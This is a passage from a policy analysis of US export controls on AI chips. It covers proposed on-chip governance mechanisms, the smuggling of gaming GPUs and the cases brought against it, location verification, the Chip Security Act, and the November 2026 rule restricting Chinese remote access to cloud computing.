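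A cap on links or cycles may become outdated as AI methods change. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that could enforce different rules over time. A second chip, the guarantee processor, would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor its instructions and data. It could count operations, prove to an inspector what the AI chip had or had not done, or require a license from all or most of a group of governments. If it detected an intrusion, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

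This could stop much more than the other locks, but it would also be more intrusive. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, and Ansari found no published work on how much this would slow the chip down. A false alarm might also destroy a very expensive chip.

Control of the keys and the design is a political problem as much as a technical one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. In their example, this raises the overhead from 5% to 10%. They also propose that inspectors monitor the factories and examine about one in every 1,000 finished devices. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but less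 than a 10% chance of detecting a batch of 100. Small batches matter because an attacker may need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model.

### How close these locks are to use

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that a working prototype or product exists, and "near-term" that the remaining work is engineering. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" covers those with no clear way to build them. These are the ratings that bear on the locks above:

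| Mechanism | Rating | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on cluster size in outside network equipment | Near-term | Needs no change to the chips |
| Limits on links built into the chip | Speculative | No such chip exists |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | The H100 has counters, but Nvidia made them for debugging |
| Off-switches tied to a license | Requires R&D | A detailed circuit design exists |
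| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D | Could reuse open designs for security chips |
| Approval by several parties before a training run | Speculative | No prototype |

The locks would add little to the cost of the silicon. In one design by Petrie, 10,000 small off-switches spread across a chip would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the number in an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks would have room for the protections that payment cards need to stop attackers from working out their secrets from changes in power use.

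Time is a more serious obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread. If work began in early 2027, the locks would be in wide use between 2032 and 2035. Petrie thought in April 2024 that the firmware version could be ready within a year. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which proposes slowing a chip by degrees instead of switching it off, repeats an assessment that enforcement mechanisms are still largely policy proposals.

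These locks can be useful without being unbreakable. Ansari argues that breaking a lock should cost companies and well-funded criminal groups more than complying. A state with a specialized laboratory could open almost any chip, but opening thousands would be uneconomic, so the realistic goal is to ensure that tampering leaves evidence. The footage of Chinese workshops gives no indication that they can alter a processor's circuits, so a lock inside the die would probably stop them unless somebody found and shared a way to exploit a flaw in its software.

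### Makers' objections and proponents' replies

In its January 2024 response to the request, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) warned that the main harm would be lost trust. Foreign customers would avoid American chips if they feared for their privacy or thought the US government could monitor them. Events in 2025 supported this warning. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, but Nvidia denied there were any. In August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected both backdoors and kill switches, arguing that hackers as well as governments could exploit a deliberate weakness. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which a researcher found a serious flaw.

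Supporters answer that much of this technology is already in use. CNAS (2024) points to similar locks in iPhones, Google's data centers and video games. The technical blog struct (2024) compares the proposals to digital rights management, the software that stops people from copying films and games. Reber replied to the phone comparison that owners themselves control features such as remote wiping, while someone else would control a kill switch. This distinction is fair, and better engineering does not remove it.

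The proposals involve less surveillance than the association's warning suggests. An offline license needs no live connection and can reveal as little as who owns a chip and how long it runs. A guarantee processor could collect far more information, so Aarne and Petrie want open designs and a public justification for each design choice. They take the fear of hidden weaknesses seriously, noting long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would prevent the US government from acting alone, but would make the lock less useful for enforcing American export controls.

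Chipmakers might accept a lock in return for sales. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to promise that new restrictions will not apply to chips with approved security features. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a similar bargain and would allow more time to comply where a mechanism needs years of research. The offer would have to be generous, because Nvidia has been able to seek approval to sell H200s to China without any such lock since January 2026.

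The proposals concern a tiny fraction of the more than a trillion semiconductors shipped each year, the volume that made the association doubt anyone could track them this way. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, or about 2.5 million out of a trillion. Gaming cards would add many millions more, whose owners are much harder to reach. The association asked BIS to exempt chips sold from stock at retail, and Aarne and Petrie think consumer GPUs could probably be exempt from their scheme too. But they list stockpiles of legal chips without guarantee processors as one way to defeat it, so someone would still have to decide which chips need a lock and revise that decision as gaming cards improve.

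## Resale, smuggling and tracing

Gaming cards on sale today have none of the licensing or cluster locks that researchers have proposed. To keep a card from reaching restricted users after its first sale, governments rely on legal duties that pass from owner to owner and on ways of tracing the card.

### How the control follows a card

Suppose a shop in Texas sells an RTX 5090 to a customer, who resells it to a dealer in Los Angeles. The dealer ships it to a trader in Malaysia, who sends it to a company in Shenzhen. The two American sales need no license. The shipment to Malaysia is an export, which may need a license since November 2026. The shipment to Shenzhen is a reexport, which needs a license or BIS's approval under the NAC exception.

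None of these sales ends the control, because US export controls apply to GPU hardware "in perpetuity", according to *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. If the Malaysian trader skips the license, the card carries the "taint" of that violation. Someone who buys the card knowing about the violation can break US law even from outside the United States. The civil penalty can reach the greater of about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, so a fine over a single card could far exceed its price. To collect it, BIS would have to find the owner and have some means of making them pay.

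Exporters can face penalties even for honest mistakes, but for a shop that sells only within the United States, liability depends mostly on what it knew. The EAR define knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer if a seller ignored the facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

BIS publishes a list of warning signs, or "red flags". One is a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business. Others are a buyer who offers cash for something expensive, turns down the usual installation and support, or gives a freight company as the final destination. A seller who sees no red flags can generally take the customer's word. One who does see a red flag should:

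1. ask who will use the product, where and for what;
2. compare the answers with everything else it knows about the customer;
3. stop the sale if doubts remain, or take the matter to BIS.

### Why shop sales defeat these checks

Customer checks work best when a seller has a few customers who place large orders. A compliance officer can spend days checking an order for 27 servers with eight H100s each, or 216 chips. A buyer would need about 1,020 RTX 5090s to match those chips in training arithmetic. Twenty people could collect that many in a year by each buying one card a week, and each purchase would look like an ordinary purchase by a gamer.

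A shop also has no reason to ask for an end-use statement, in which a business buyer declares how it will use controlled goods. GamersNexus interviewed a Chinese national living in the United States who bought video cards, removed the GPUs and shipped them to companies in China. The shops probably took the buyer for an ordinary customer.

The second-hand market abroad makes tracing even harder because much of it is legal. The RTX 4090 was outside the chip controls for its first year, so Chinese shops sold it lawfully until BIS rewrote the rule in October 2023. An investigator who finds one in Shenzhen today can't tell whether it was smuggled without knowing when it left the factory and who bought it first. GamersNexus reporters similarly found a pile of GPUs that had since become controlled. They also met a professor who was anxious to stress that the chips were "legally obtained".

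Chinese law does not forbid buying these products, and the reporters found an ordinary market for them in China. Several people answered the same question with the idiom "open one eye, close one eye", which means to turn a blind eye.

GamersNexus recorded over 12 hours of interviews with traders, repairers and users, most of whom led the reporters to someone else in the chain. One smuggler tested GPUs on a rig in a Prius, which he or she drove around several western US states. Following referrals is a good way to learn how a hidden trade works, but people who introduce one another are not a representative sample, so the interviews are weak evidence of how many cards pass through this trade.

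### What prosecutors allege

The largest recent case involving gaming cards began on October 1, 2026, when federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade, a small computer company near Los Angeles. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he is charged with using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle servers with American GPUs to China. An FBI official went further, saying that Lui had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government. No court has yet tested these allegations.

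The indictment, as reported in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), alleges that EarthMade sent servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 under documents that named acceptable users. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice afterward told an official in Malaysia that a buyer in China had received them.

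Prosecutors named two gaming cards in the case, according to *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named* (Connor, 2026). Naming them does not show that gaming cards made up much of the $300 million. The 27 servers cost about $281,000 each. Eight H100s alone cost $200,000 to $240,000 in 2023, while eight RTX 4090s cost about $13,000 at their launch price, so the order almost certainly contained data center chips. The RTX 5090 went on sale only in January 2025, after the period covered by the charges, so prosecutors may have named it as an example of a controlled product.

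Other prosecutions involve different methods of concealment:

- **A false buyer.** In a Tampa case, a company called Janford Realtor allegedly posed as the customer for GPUs bound for China. Prosecutors said it had never completed a real estate deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).
- **A false destination.** The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* concerns ALX Solutions, a California company that made at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Those companies never paid for the goods. The money came from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million in a single payment.
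- **A false product.** In Houston, buyers allegedly told sellers that the GPUs were for American customers or for countries that needed no license. Workers then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and the paperwork described the goods as generic computer parts, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

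A diligent seller could have caught the first of these, and a bank could have noticed the payments in the second. The third was much harder to spot because each seller saw only a plausible customer.

In the biggest case, which Kovar reports involved $2.5 billion of servers, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men in March 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The broker Willy Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November, and the third man is still at large. Taiwanese prosecutors separately allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip entered China. Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) covers another American indictment, which concerns a company that rents out computing power.

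These cases show that smuggling happens on a large scale and how people do it. They are a poor guide to the total amount because they include only the schemes that investigators found. They also mostly involve servers, and few prosecutors would spend years on a case against someone who mailed a dozen gaming cards to Hong Kong.

### Estimates of the total

Some researchers have started from the buyers in China instead. Connor (2026), in *$4.6 billion NVIDIA importer linked to supply network*, describes an investigation that followed restricted GPUs into China through universities, Southeast Asian trade routes and companies with opaque ownership. Universities are useful to investigate because they are named institutions that can't easily disappear. But a university's purchase shows where a chip ended up, not which earlier sellers knew its destination. The $4.6 billion in the title refers to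 the importer and is not an estimate of smuggled goods.

The boldest estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, possibly up to 1.5 million GPUs, has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*.

The higher number is based on about one kilowatt per GPU, including its share of the server and cooling. That is reasonable for an H100, which can itself draw up to 700 watts. Nvidia's newest chips use much more, and at two kilowatts each, the same power would supply 750,000 of them.

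This estimate is uncertain. At the EarthMade order's price of about $35,000 per GPU, 1.5 million GPUs would cost some $53 billion. The EarthMade and Super Micro cases together come to about 5% of that, so either prosecutors have found very little of the trade or the estimate is too high. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to their owners and attributed 1.12 million to China, fewer than SemiAnalysis's upper figure for smuggled chips alone. Another 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners, so a large hidden stock is possible but unproven. Neither SemiAnalysis's estimate nor Epoch's count covers gaming cards.

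In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, but maintained that the company had complied with the controls, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Days earlier, Nvidia had announced a new compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board.

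### Registries, audits and warranties

A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include a registry. They consider it practical to track new AI chips from the factory because so few companies do the advanced packaging or make the high-bandwidth memory.

Their analysis leaves out consumer GPUs. A gaming card uses neither that packaging nor that memory, but Nvidia could still record every processor when TSMC makes it. Resales would be harder to trace, because someone who sells a gaming card for cash has no reason to report it, unlike a cloud company selling 1,000 servers, which has lawyers and keeps accounts.

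A registry also needs a reliable way to match each entry to a physical device. In the Super Micro case, according to EconoTimes, prosecutors cite a December 2025 recording in which Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to switch the servers' serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun then allegedly answered inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Stickers are even less useful on rebuilt gaming cards, because workshops move the processor to a new board. A registry would have to use an identity stored inside the processor, which an inspector can read with software.

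The seller's audits failed in the same case. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at a buyer's site in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real machines were already in China. According to EconoTimes, one auditor was staying with a buyer at the time.

Inspectors could have caught such a trick by switching some machines on. If half of the 2,107 servers were fakes, inspectors who tested ten at random would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. If only 5% were fakes, they would have to test about 60 for a 95% chance of finding one. For this to work, the inspectors have to pick the machines themselves and arrive without much warning.

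Manufacturers can also refuse to repair or support chips found where export rules prohibit them. This affects owners of large clusters, who need spare parts and software help, more than owners of gaming cards, whose warranties usually come from card makers such as Asus and Gigabyte. Independent shops in China already repair controlled GPUs. A strict refusal would also hurt people who bought a used card without knowing its history.

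### Finding a chip by the speed of light

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It does not need GPS, which often fails indoors and is fairly easy to fake:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

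A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways, so:

greatest distance = reply time × 200 ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and a 10-millisecond reply would prove that the chip was not in Shenzhen.

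The owner cannot make a chip seem closer than it is. Slow equipment, a roundabout cable route and the time needed to sign the number all add delay, which makes the chip seem farther away. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fiber, but using them would extend the limit only to 1,500 kilometers.

The method is weaker near a border. Taipei is about 250 kilometers from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, so a server in Taipei could rule out Fuzhou only if the reply took less than 2.5 milliseconds. A data center with a direct fiber connection might reply that quickly if the server is nearby. A home connection often adds 10 or 20 milliseconds regardless of distance, so a gamer in Taipei who had done nothing wrong would fail the test.

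Someone who extracted the key from a chip could use a small computer in Singapore to answer the server's requests while the chip ran in China. A successful reply also shows only where the chip was at that moment, so the server has to repeat the check. A missing reply is ambiguous, because a smuggled card kept offline looks the same to the server as an unused card in storage.

### The Chip Security Act

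Congress is close to requiring such checks. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have given companies 180 days to add location verification to exported chips. It would also have let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's location and end user, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version in March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. That version allows a year instead of 180 days and accepts several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including periodic audits at the customer's site. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June to add the act to the annual defense bill kept the one-year deadline and called for a mechanism that could reliably verify whether someone had illegally diverted a chip.

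Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the alleged sticker swap the night before an inspection would be an example of such preparation. The Commerce Department would choose among the permitted mechanisms, so it could require signed replies from every chip or little more than paperwork.

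On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including the Chip Security Act and other chip measures in the defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, the House published the text of the defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. As of December 9, the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

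The Senate version introduced in the U.S. Congress covers chips and computers in entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the control list, along with products in two related paragraphs, 3A001.z and 4A003.z. The act would therefore apply to the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, because both score at least 4,800, but not to the RTX 5080 or the RTX 5090 D V2. A July 2025 draft filed with the House Rules Committee would have let the Commerce Department narrow the definition to products marketed for AI data centers. If the final law includes that power, officials could exempt every gaming card.

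Even without such a release, the act has a gap for gaming cards. It applies to products that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country, so a card sold in a Texas store doesn't need a mechanism. A smuggler who buys it there is very unlikely to add one. The gap would close only if Nvidia put the same mechanism in every card it made.

Nvidia could probably do that. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not confirm the account, and Foster wants the bill to pass. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested,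 and potentially infeasible" in March. "Untested" is easier to defend than "infeasible", because the physics is simple and data center chips already have the signing circuits.

### Privacy and backdoors

A signed reply shows that a particular chip is on, along with its internet address and rough distance from the server. It does not reveal what the chip is computing, and the server cannot switch the chip off. This is a minor intrusion for a data center, whose address is often public, but a gamer's internet address usually identifies a household. A registry that linked that address to a name and a serial number would give the US government a list of foreign citizens and the times they used their computers.

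China has objected to chip tracking on national security grounds. When its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. The bill had therefore begun to damage trust in Nvidia in China before any chip contained the feature. The complaint also suits Beijing, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips, but customers who don't share that aim may still dislike hardware with tracking functions required by a foreign government.

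Open designs would partly answer this objection, because outsiders could confirm that the chip sends only the signed reply. They would not satisfy a buyer who objects to sending the reply at all.

### From thousands of servers to millions of cards

BIS is a small agency for this job. Its roughly 600 employees write rules, process licenses for all kinds of goods, and investigate violations. Congress provided about $235 million for 2026, up from $191 million when IAPS urged an increase. Only about a dozen BIS officers work abroad. In 2025, according to CNAS, one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

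That is sparse coverage even for servers, but a thousand servers may be in a handful of buildings, and a team could test a sample in a day or two. A million gaming cards are spread across roughly a million homes. An officer making three visits a day could see about 660 owners a year, so visiting every owner once in a year would take about 1,500 officers, two and a half times the entire staff of BIS. Most countries would also not let American officials into people's homes.

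Location verification scales better because software queries the cards. The work shifts to investigating cards that don't respond. If 5% of a million cards failed to respond in a given month because their owners were traveling, had changed computers or had thrown the card away, BIS would have 50,000 cases to sort through, nearly all innocent. It could ignore single cards and look for patterns, such as several hundred cards that one distributor sold in the same week and that never came online.

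Looking for patterns of that kind is probably the best way to detect smuggling of gaming cards, and it does not require tracking anyone at home. The Chinese workshops that rebuild RTX 5090s have worked from stacks of unopened retail boxes, which suggests that somebody diverted the cards in bulk before they reached gamers. Nvidia and its card makers could record which distributor received each processor. Investigators who obtained a few rebuilt cards could then read the identities stored in the processors and trace them to a wholesaler, which BIS can audit and fine if US law reaches it. The twenty people buying one card a week would still escape detection, but they would need a year to match one order for 27 servers.

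## Access through the cloud

A company in Shenzhen can rent GPUs that stay in Malaysia, so it has no chips to smuggle. It opens an account with a cloud company, uploads its code and data, trains a model on the rented chips and downloads the finished weights. At 200 megabits per second, a model with eight billion 16-bit weights takes about 11 minutes to download. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, would take about nine hours.

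Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators on December 3, 2026 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, according to *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). Huang also called remote access "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole. He had a point, since BIS had told companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company could often rent thousands of H100s without a license, even though it needed one to buy a single H100.

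### Attempts to control cloud access before November 2026

The Commerce Department first tried to identify the customers. In January 2024 it proposed requiring American cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, and to verify the customer's identity. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers collect and verify the same information.

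The proposal would not have stopped a Chinese company from renting chips. It also covered only American cloud companies and their resellers, so a Singaporean company that bought its own Nvidia servers would not have had to identify its customers. The reporting requirement for large models was based on President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked.

The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of certain advanced models, so a foreign customer who trained one on American servers might need a license to export it. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that a cloud provider could be aiding a violation in such cases and should ask whether the customer planned to export the model. BIS never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the control on weights.

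When BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, it issued guidance on cloud companies abroad. An exporter could need a license if it knew that a foreign data center would use the chips to train models for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the models would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance did not cover ordinary commercial training, and the condition about how the models would be used made it weak, because a cloud company rarely knows what a customer will do with a finished model.

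The January 2026 policy on the H200 dealt with a different group of cloud customers, those who rent from companies in China. To get a license, the exporter has to show that the recipient will use what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorized remote users. These users include companies on US restricted lists and those tied to foreign militaries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). A Chinese cloud company thus has to screen its own customers on behalf of the US government, which has few ways to check that it does.

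The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to give BIS explicit power to regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled chip over a network, much as it regulates exports. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another, by 369 votes to 22, in January 2026. The act was still not law in early December 2026, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it on December 4 as upcoming legislation. It is not among the three chip bills reported to be in the House's defense package.

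### How section 744.24 works

The rule of November 19, 2026 added section 744.24 to the EAR. It does not turn the rental into an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes it that way. BIS instead controls the shipment of chips to the data center and any later change in how the data center uses them. An exporter has to work through these questions:

1. Are the goods on the covered list? Morrison Foerster gives the list as entries 3A090 and 4A090, related products in paragraphs ending in ".z", and associated software and technology. It leaves out separate high-bandwidth memory, 3A090.c.
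2. Will a data center anywhere abroad use them to provide computing power to or for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there?
3. Will that computing power exceed an aggregate TPP of 12 million?
4. Does the exporter know this, or at least know that it is highly probable?

If every answer is yes, the exporter needs a license, and BIS reviews applications case by case. A controlled chip remains controlled when it is built into a foreign-made server, however small its share of the server's value.

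Under the headquarters test, a subsidiary is covered if its parent is based in China. If a Chinese company's Dublin subsidiary rents chips in a Norwegian data center, the test therefore applies. It does not cover an independent Dublin business owned by a Chinese citizen, because the owner's nationality is irrelevant. Minority stakes are less clear. Rogelberg notes that ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business. That stake would hardly make ByteDance the parent, but BIS also expects data centers and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control.

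The control also applies after delivery. Suppose a data center operator in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later rents them all to a Chinese company. The operator then needs a license for the change of use, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

Data centers that were already serving such customers when the rule came out have a 90-day deadline from BIS, February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This threat is vaguer than the fines for an unlicensed shipment, but it is serious for a company that has to buy new chips every year or two.

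Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone, are exempt because BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on what the chips are doing, though, and a chip that ranks videos can later be used to train a language model. ByteDance does both kinds of work on a very large scale. To know whether the exemption applied, a data center renting whole servers to ByteDance would need either access to the company's software or a good deal of trust in what the company told it.

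### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips a data center can rent out before it passes the threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Within 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 201 | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 5,284 | 2,272 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,708 | 2,549, if it counts | No |

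Three of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell Ultra racks exceed the limit. Volunteers trained Pluralis-8B over the internet in 40 days. Running at 40% of their peak rate, 758 H100s could do the same arithmetic in little more than a day, but they would need about four years for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. The limit therefore leaves enough computing power for small and medium models and for fine-tuning, but not for the largest training runs on a single site.

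TPP also makes the limit stricter for gaming cards than for data center chips. Training normally requires totals to be kept in 32 bits, and in that mode 2,272 RTX 4090s have only half the computing rate of 758 H100s.

Remote access remains much less restricted than physical shipment, although BIS presents the rule as bringing the two into line. A Chinese company needs a license to import a single H100, but a French data center can rent that company 757 of them without a license.

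The rule leaves it somewhat unclear whether to count customers' computing power separately or together. BIS refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country, and in another to "companies". If three unrelated Chinese customers each rented 300 H100s at one site, each would have about 4.7 million TPP, well under the limit, but together they would have 14.2 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve such customers from the rest, and advises companies to address the threshold in their comments to BIS.

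The threshold also does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A customer who uses 700 H100s for a year stays below it, while one who uses 7,000 for a week exceeds it, even though the first gets more than five times as much computing.

The limit also applies across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid it just by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites of 400 H100s each would together exceed the limit if the same software managed them as one system, but they would probably count separately if they shared only an owner.

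BIS may clarify some of these points after the comment period, but it did not draft the rule by itself. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

### Clouds built from gaming cards

Section 744.24 uses the same boundary between gaming and data center hardware as the rest of the chip controls. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are on the covered list, but the RTX 4090 D, RTX 5080 and RTX 5090 D V2 are not. Sending those three to a data center with Chinese customers does not by itself require a license under this section.

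A cloud company in Vietnam could therefore install 10,000 RTX 4090 Ds in a data center and rent them all to a Chinese developer. Their aggregate TPP would be 47 million, almost four times the threshold. This weakens the controls less than it might appear to, because the United States lets Chinese companies buy these cards, and it would make little sense to forbid them to rent what they can own. The cards would be useful mainly for inference, and using them in a data center would breach Nvidia's driver license.

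Data centers that mix controlled and uncontrolled chips are harder to assess. A site might rent a Chinese company 700 H100s, totaling 11.1 million TPP, and 500 RTX 4090 Ds, totaling 2.4 million. If the uncontrolled chips count toward the limit, the site is already over it and needs a license for its next H100. If they don't count, the site can add 57 more H100s without a license. BIS says it aims to limit access to "significant volumes of advanced SI semiconductors" (SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). That wording favors counting only controlled chips, but the threshold refers to computing power, so a cautious operator would count both kinds.

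Marketplaces such as Salad pay people for the use of their idle gaming PCs. One RTX 4090 has less than 0.05% of the threshold, so no single home comes close. For the rule to apply, BIS would have to treat each home as a data center and thousands of homes as linked data centers. Most people would not call a home PC a data center, and although a marketplace balances work across its machines, it does not normally replicate data among them as a unified whole.

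A gamer in Germany would also rarely know whose program was running on the card. A rule could more realistically target the marketplace, which signs up the customers, takes their payments and can add up what each one rents. But the marketplace usually neither owns nor ships the cards, and BIS built this control around people who export or transfer them. If a Chinese company rented 3,000 RTX 4090s through such a site, it would exceed the computing threshold, and it is doubtful that anyone involved would need a license.

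### Licenses for five countries

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose the five because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The requirement applies to any quantity of chips, regardless of who rents them. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

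The two requirements overlap, and the result depends on where the data center is, who owns it and who its customers are.

| Shipment of 2,000 H100s | License because of the location? | License under 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Johor, local customers | Yes | No |
| American company in Johor, local customers | No, with reports | No |
| American company in Johor, one large Chinese customer | No, with reports | Yes |
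| French company in Paris, local customers | No | No |
| French company in Paris, one large Chinese customer | No | Yes |
| Any company in Texas, one large Chinese customer | No | No |

The license requirement in the first row burdens honest buyers the most. A Malaysian bank that wants a few H100s for its own fraud detection has to apply for a license, while an American competitor next door does not. Gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more also need a license, unless the Advanced Computing Authorized exception still covers them.

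BIS also warned other governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions and new license requirements. Konstantin Pilz of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, told Fortune that smuggling networks will probably move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

An export rule cannot easily close the gap in the last row of the table, because chips in Texas have not been exported. The center estimates that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centers in the United States. It attributes most of that to ByteDance, with the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, or some 300 times the threshold. That figure is very rough, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

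Chinese companies may have reason to avoid this route. Rogelberg cites the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which wrote that they probably prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders. The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap by regulating the use of a chip instead of its shipment.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

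BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", noting that exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips abroad for a company with a Chinese parent. On a broad reading, a Malaysian data center that ordered servers for one Chinese tenant should already have had a license, because it was buying them for that tenant.

Morrison Foerster describes the rule's assertions about earlier data center deals as significant but contestable. The companies seem to have the better argument for ordinary cloud services. The 2009 and 2014 opinions treated computing capacity as a service outside the EAR, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows this position without entirely overturning it. Under the May 2025 guidance, exporters needed a license only if they knew of a military intelligence or weapons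 use. That limit would have been pointless if every large rental to a Chinese company had needed a license. The House would also have had less reason to vote twice to give BIS this power if BIS already had it.

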